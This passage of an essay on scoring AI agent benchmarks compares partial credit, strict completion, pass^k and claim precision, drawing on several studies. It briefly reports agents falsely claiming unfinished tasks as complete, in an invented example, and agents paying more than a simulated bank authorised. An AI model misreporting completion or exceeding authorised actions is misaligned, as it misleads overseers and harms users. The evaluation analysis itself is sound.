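These results support the new score less strongly than the argument for it does. The gap between the two scores goes from 5 points to 6, then 10, then back to 6 as tasks get longer, although Khanal and colleagues report that it widens on long tasks. Unfinished runs earned about a fifth of the credit or less, so few of them can have resembled the agent that completes eight subtasks out of ten. On the longest tasks, the two scores rank the ten models in the same order except for one neighbouring pair. The models completed about half of those tasks on average, so the strict score was already enough to distinguish most of them.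 The case for the Graceful Degradation Score is stronger on tasks that agents almost never finish, and its developers recommend it as the main measure for those tasks.

A partial score also depends on how designers weight the subtasks. In one task, an agent has to fix a program that sends too many queries to a database. Finding the cause is worth 0.25 even if the agent never fixes it, and passing the supplied tests is worth only 0.20.

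### Seeing progress before completion

A strict score can stay near zero while agents steadily improve. Suppose a task has 27 checks and an agent passes each one independently. If its pass rate per check rises from 80% to 90%, its completion rate rises only from 0.2% to 6%. A further rise to 99% takes the completion rate to 76%. Someone who saw only completion rates would see little progress and then a sudden jump.

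Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument about language models in their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many abilities that had seemed to appear abruptly as models grew had improved gradually, and that all-or-nothing scoring had produced the apparent jump. For someone who needs the whole task done, though, the jump in completed tasks is real. The jump should be less abrupt on agent benchmarks than in this calculation, because failures cluster in some of the tasks.

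Li and colleagues expect near misses to show progress before pass rates do, but their own results are inconclusive. Kimi K2.6 had five near misses and no passes, and Kimi K2.7 Code, a later model from the same company, passed three tasks. However, GLM 5.1 passed two tasks and the later GLM 5.2 passed only one.

Partial credit is most valuable when evaluators want to detect an ability before a model fully has it. For example, they may have a model attack a simulated company network in ten stages, including breaking into one machine, stealing a password, moving to other machines and reaching protected data. Suppose three successive models complete an average of three, five and eight stages, but none ever finishes the attack. The rising stage counts give defenders some warning, while the completion rate is zero for all three. An unfinished attack can also do harm, because a model that gets stuck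 at stage eight may already have stolen passwords, and a human attacker could take over from there.

The number of stages doesn't show how soon a model will complete the attack. One difficult stage might hold models up for years, or a new model might pass it at the first attempt. An average treats every stage as equally hard, so evaluators can make the warning more useful by publishing how often a model passes each stage and how much help it needs.

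### Credit for beating the pass mark

Strict scores also stop separating agents when most agents pass. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten agents were within 3.6 points, and no two of them differed significantly. Stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's solutions that had originally passed, while neighbouring agents were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

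Five of the benchmarks produce a graded result, such as a program's speed, and have a reference to compare it with, such as an expert's solution. Dong and colleagues scored the same runs in three ways and counted the statistically distinct tiers among the top ten agents (SWE-fficiency had only seven agents). More tiers mean a finer ranking.

| Benchmark | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference as well |
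|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency, speeding up existing software | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| AlgoTune, speeding up numerical programs | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| METR's task suite | 3 | 3 | no data |
| MLE-bench, machine-learning contests | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that pass-or-fail scoring hides real differences between agents. Their results support this on some benchmarks but give only limited support for crediting unfinished work. Partial credit capped at the reference score ranked agents more finely on one benchmark, made no difference on three and ranked them less finely on MLE-bench. On ALE-Bench, where the reference is the median human contestant's score, nearly half of the runs beat it, so only extra credit for exceeding it separated the leading agents.

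Dong and colleagues split the ALE-Bench models by release date. Partial credit up to the median human's result separated the ten best models released by the end of 2025 into two tiers, where pass-or-fail scoring found one. It made no difference among the ten best newer models. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's result separated the newer models better but gave 89% of the older ones zero on every task.

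For tasks that measure a positive quantity, Dong and colleagues propose the score

$$s = G \cdot \min\!\left(3,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the agent's result, $J_{\text{base}}$ is a weak baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is a strong reference. $G$ is 1 if the work passes its acceptance checks and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to speed up a program and an expert has made it four times faster. An agent that doubles the program's speed scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes the program 16 times faster scores 2. A fast program that gives wrong answers scores 0. The limit of 3 keeps a single task from dominating the average.

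To look for differences that pass-or-fail grading doesn't measure, the researchers also ran four models on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Three of the models tied on passes. In one task, all of their runs produced a program fast enough to pass, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. A score like this is useful only for tasks where a passing result can still be improved, which isn't true of a correct expense claim, for instance. Eighteen of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and the researchers found no such tasks in their samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified or tau2-bench.

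### When an agent runs out of steps

Benchmarks differ in how they treat an agent that reaches its limit before it submits anything. *OPAL* (2026), which tests agents on improving libraries of mathematical proofs, grades whatever is in the agent's files when the budget runs out. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) does the same with small coding models. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) counts such runs as failures.

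Counting unsubmitted work can reverse a ranking. Suppose that, on 100 tasks, agent A submits 40 correct solutions and runs out of steps before submitting another five correct ones. Agent B submits 30 correct solutions and runs out of steps before submitting another 20. A leads by 40 to 30 if only submitted work counts, but B leads by 50 to 45 if the grader also counts unsubmitted work.

Agents could plausibly leave correct work behind like this, because they often keep going after solving the problem. In the main tests of *Termination Lag* (2026), coding agents that solved a task took a median of 35–60% of their steps after first producing a correct solution. They spent most of those steps checking and exploring, but sometimes broke the solution with a later edit. An agent that reaches its limit during this phase may leave a correct solution unsubmitted.

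A benchmark finds that solution by running its hidden tests. A user without those tests would have to read the files and judge the code themselves. The agent's own tests are only partly reliable. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), which studied eight open models, the code failed hidden tests in about 30% of the runs in which the agent had passed a test of its own. Grading unsubmitted work therefore shows what an agent can produce, which is relevant to a company that runs reliable tests on all its agents' work, submitted or not. For anyone else, the score for submitted work is closer to what they would get.

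### When half a job is worth having

Unfinished work is useful if the user can use its parts separately and see where the finished part ends, and if stopping halfway does no harm. Suppose an agent translates the first 20 pages of a 40-page manual. A reader can use those pages, the change of language shows where the translation ends, and another translator can continue from there. A partial score of 50% describes this result fairly. If the agent had instead left out scattered sentences, it might score 95%, but the user could find the omissions only by comparing the whole translation with the original.

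Suppose an agent has to pay 200 suppliers and stops after 100. If it recorded each payment, a person could easily pay the other 100. If it kept no reliable record, running the job again would pay some suppliers twice, and stopping there would leave others unpaid. Somebody would first have to check the bank's records, which could take longer than making the payments by hand. Both runs would earn 50% for the payments, but the second would leave the user much more work.

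Agents' reports often leave it unclear which parts of a task are finished. In an audit for *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), readers of agents' reports answered 51% of questions about the state of the task correctly, while the agents that had done the work answered 94% correctly. The audit deliberately mixed questions that readers had answered well with ones they had answered badly, so it doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

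The software around an agent can also hide what happened. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) studied public reports of people losing control of coding agents. In some cases, the software showed an error for a change that had succeeded, or a "Continue" button repeated the same step. The study recommends that agents distinguish completed actions from cancelled ones and mark repeated changes so that a retry can't duplicate work.

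A high partial score can also hide damage. *RepoClean* (2026) tests whether agents can remove obsolete code from a project, and measures how much of the right code they delete. If the final tests take too long, the run scores zero for solving the task but keeps its credit for deletion. So an agent can earn that credit without any evidence that the program still works, and a user might prefer the original code.

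### Mandatory checks in Bank-World

A benchmark can stop partial credit from rewarding harmful work by making some requirements mandatory. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. An attempt scores zero if it misses any mandatory requirement and can earn partial credit otherwise.

In one task, for example, the agent has to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners according to their shares, allowing for the other assets each partner receives. In all 32 attempts, the agents used the right asset values and paid out exactly $40,000. But in 15 attempts, they left out one partner's unpaid debt of $275, so that partner received $165 too much and the others received $96.25 and $68.75 too little. A grader with separate checks for the asset values and the total would have given these 15 attempts substantial credit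 despite the incorrect payments.

The table shows results on the 25 tasks in which the agent works from a single instruction. The unfinished-run score is calculated from the two columns before it. Pass^8 is the share of tasks that a model completed in all eight attempts.

| Model | Partial score | Strict completion | Unfinished-run score | Attempts with no credit | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
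| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.8% | 55.0% | 20% | 71 of 200 | 32% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51.3% | 38.5% | 21% | 95 of 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.8% | 42.0% | 3% | 112 of 200 | 24% |
| Grok 4.7 | 39.0% | 34.0% | 8% | 121 of 200 | 4% |

Partial and completion scores differ by only 2 to 13 points, partly because an attempt that misses a mandatory requirement earns nothing. Gemini 4 Argon still leads Claude Opus 5.5 on partial score and trails it on completion, but 25 tasks are too few to establish either difference. The models differ much more in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 completed six of the 25 tasks in all eight attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon failed every task at least once.

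Mandatory checks can give very different errors the same score. On the tasks that involve a simulated colleague, agents sometimes made payments that didn't match the bank's approval. In one attempt, Gemini transferred $51,800 when only $43,650 was authorised. In five others, GPT-6.1 Sol paid $20.47 less than the approved amount. All six attempts scored zero. A bank may want to reject both errors, but it would also want to know which one an agent is likely to make.

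A score of zero also doesn't show how far the agent got. On the single-instruction tasks, agents reached the right main decision in 574 attempts but failed to carry out all the required actions in 173 of those. Rupawalla can report this because he kept the result of each check. Without those results, he might not be able to tell an agent that made the right decision but didn't finish the work from one that understood nothing.

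Publishing separate scores for rules and results avoids this problem. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), which tests teams of coding agents, separately scores the task, the required workflow and the limits on what agents may do. GPT-6.1 Sol completed the workflow in 78.4% of runs but succeeded at the task in only 35.2%. Qwen3-32B stayed within the limits in 37.6% of runs but completed the workflow in only 4.4%. Its score for staying within the limits would be misleading by itself, since an agent that does very little breaks few rules.

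### What to publish, and what it costs

Each of the following figures answers a different question about an agent, and some are much cheaper to collect than others.

| What to publish | What it shows | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Partial score and strict completion rate | how much work the agent does and how often it finishes | almost no extra cost, but both depend on the same checks |
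| Distribution of partial scores | whether failures are near misses or mostly blank | needs no extra runs, but is harder to read than one number |
| Results of mandatory checks | serious harm that an average can hide | somebody must decide in advance what is mandatory |
| pass^k | whether the agent can repeat a success | at least *k* runs of every task |
| Claim precision | how far to trust the agent when it says it has finished | somebody must record and classify final messages |
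| Verification and repair time | how much work is left for people | needs people's time, and depends on their skill |

The easiest improvement is to report partial credit and strict completion together, because a benchmark that calculates partial credit already has the data for both. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, publishes the share of runs that pass and the average margin over a human reference. Some runs pass without beating the reference's final score, and others beat it without passing, because a pass requires good enough results on several measures at once. *sudo L7* also calculates partial credit, weighted by the severity of each criterion, but ranks models by their pass rate.

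The benchmark's developers should choose the pass mark before they see any results. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not invent pass marks for the benchmarks that had none, because the grades were already known. Publishing the full distribution of scores lets readers see how the pass rate would change with a different pass mark.

Repeated runs can be expensive. A single run of Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* cost about $7,800, or $72.40 per task, so eight runs would cost about $63,000. Developers could instead repeat only a random sample of the tasks, but the estimate would be less precise.

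Verification and repair times are the most useful figures for deciding whether to delegate, but few benchmarks collect them. METR (2025) offers a modest example, with estimated repair times for AI-written code changes. A benchmark could go further by giving people a random sample of finished and unfinished work, without telling them which is which, and measuring how long they take to judge and repair it. It should also record which failures they miss, because reviewers who approve work without checking it will also have short verification times.

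Combining all this in one number can let the weights determine the result. When Dong and colleagues combined quality and cost on ALE-Bench, 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs of models changed places as the weight on cost changed. They recommend first reporting the share of runs that pass the acceptance checks, then quality, with cost separate.

### Two agents with the same partial score

The next table gives an example of such a report for two invented agents that each attempt 100 tasks. All checks are required, and both agents report every task they complete as complete. Reviewers know about the failures an agent admits and catch 60% of its false completion claims.

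| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial score | 64% | 64% |
| Strict completion rate | 40% | 20% |
| Unfinished-run score | 40% | 55% |
| Unfinished tasks scoring below 0.25 | 24 | 20 |
| Unfinished tasks scoring 0.25 to 0.75 | 24 | 28 |
| Unfinished tasks scoring above 0.75 | 12 | 32 |
| Tasks that fail a mandatory check | 2 | 6 |
| pass^3 | 30% | 8% |
| Completion claims | 50 | 80 |
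| Claim precision | 80% | 25% |
| Average verification time per task | 12 min | 20 min |
| Average repair time per failure caught | 40 min | 35 min |
| Failures that reviewers miss | 4 | 24 |

The agents look equal on partial score, but A finishes twice as many tasks. B's unfinished work is closer to complete, so each repair takes slightly less time. However, B falsely reports 60 tasks as finished, compared with 10 for A.

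Reviewers catch 56 failures from each agent. Checking and repair take an average of 34 minutes per task for A and 40 for B, so B still looks only slightly worse. The failures that reviewers miss make a larger difference. If each one later wastes 300 minutes, as in the earlier example, the average rises to 46 minutes per task for A and 112 for B. If the task takes 96 minutes by hand, using A would save about half of that time, while using B would add about 16 minutes.

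The result would be different if the task were to translate long manuals and both agents worked in page order. Readers could use the translated pages immediately, and the untranslated ones would be obvious whatever the agent claimed. If each check covered one page and the translations were accurate, both agents would deliver an average of 64% of each manual's pages, and a reader who needed only some of those pages would have little reason to prefer A.
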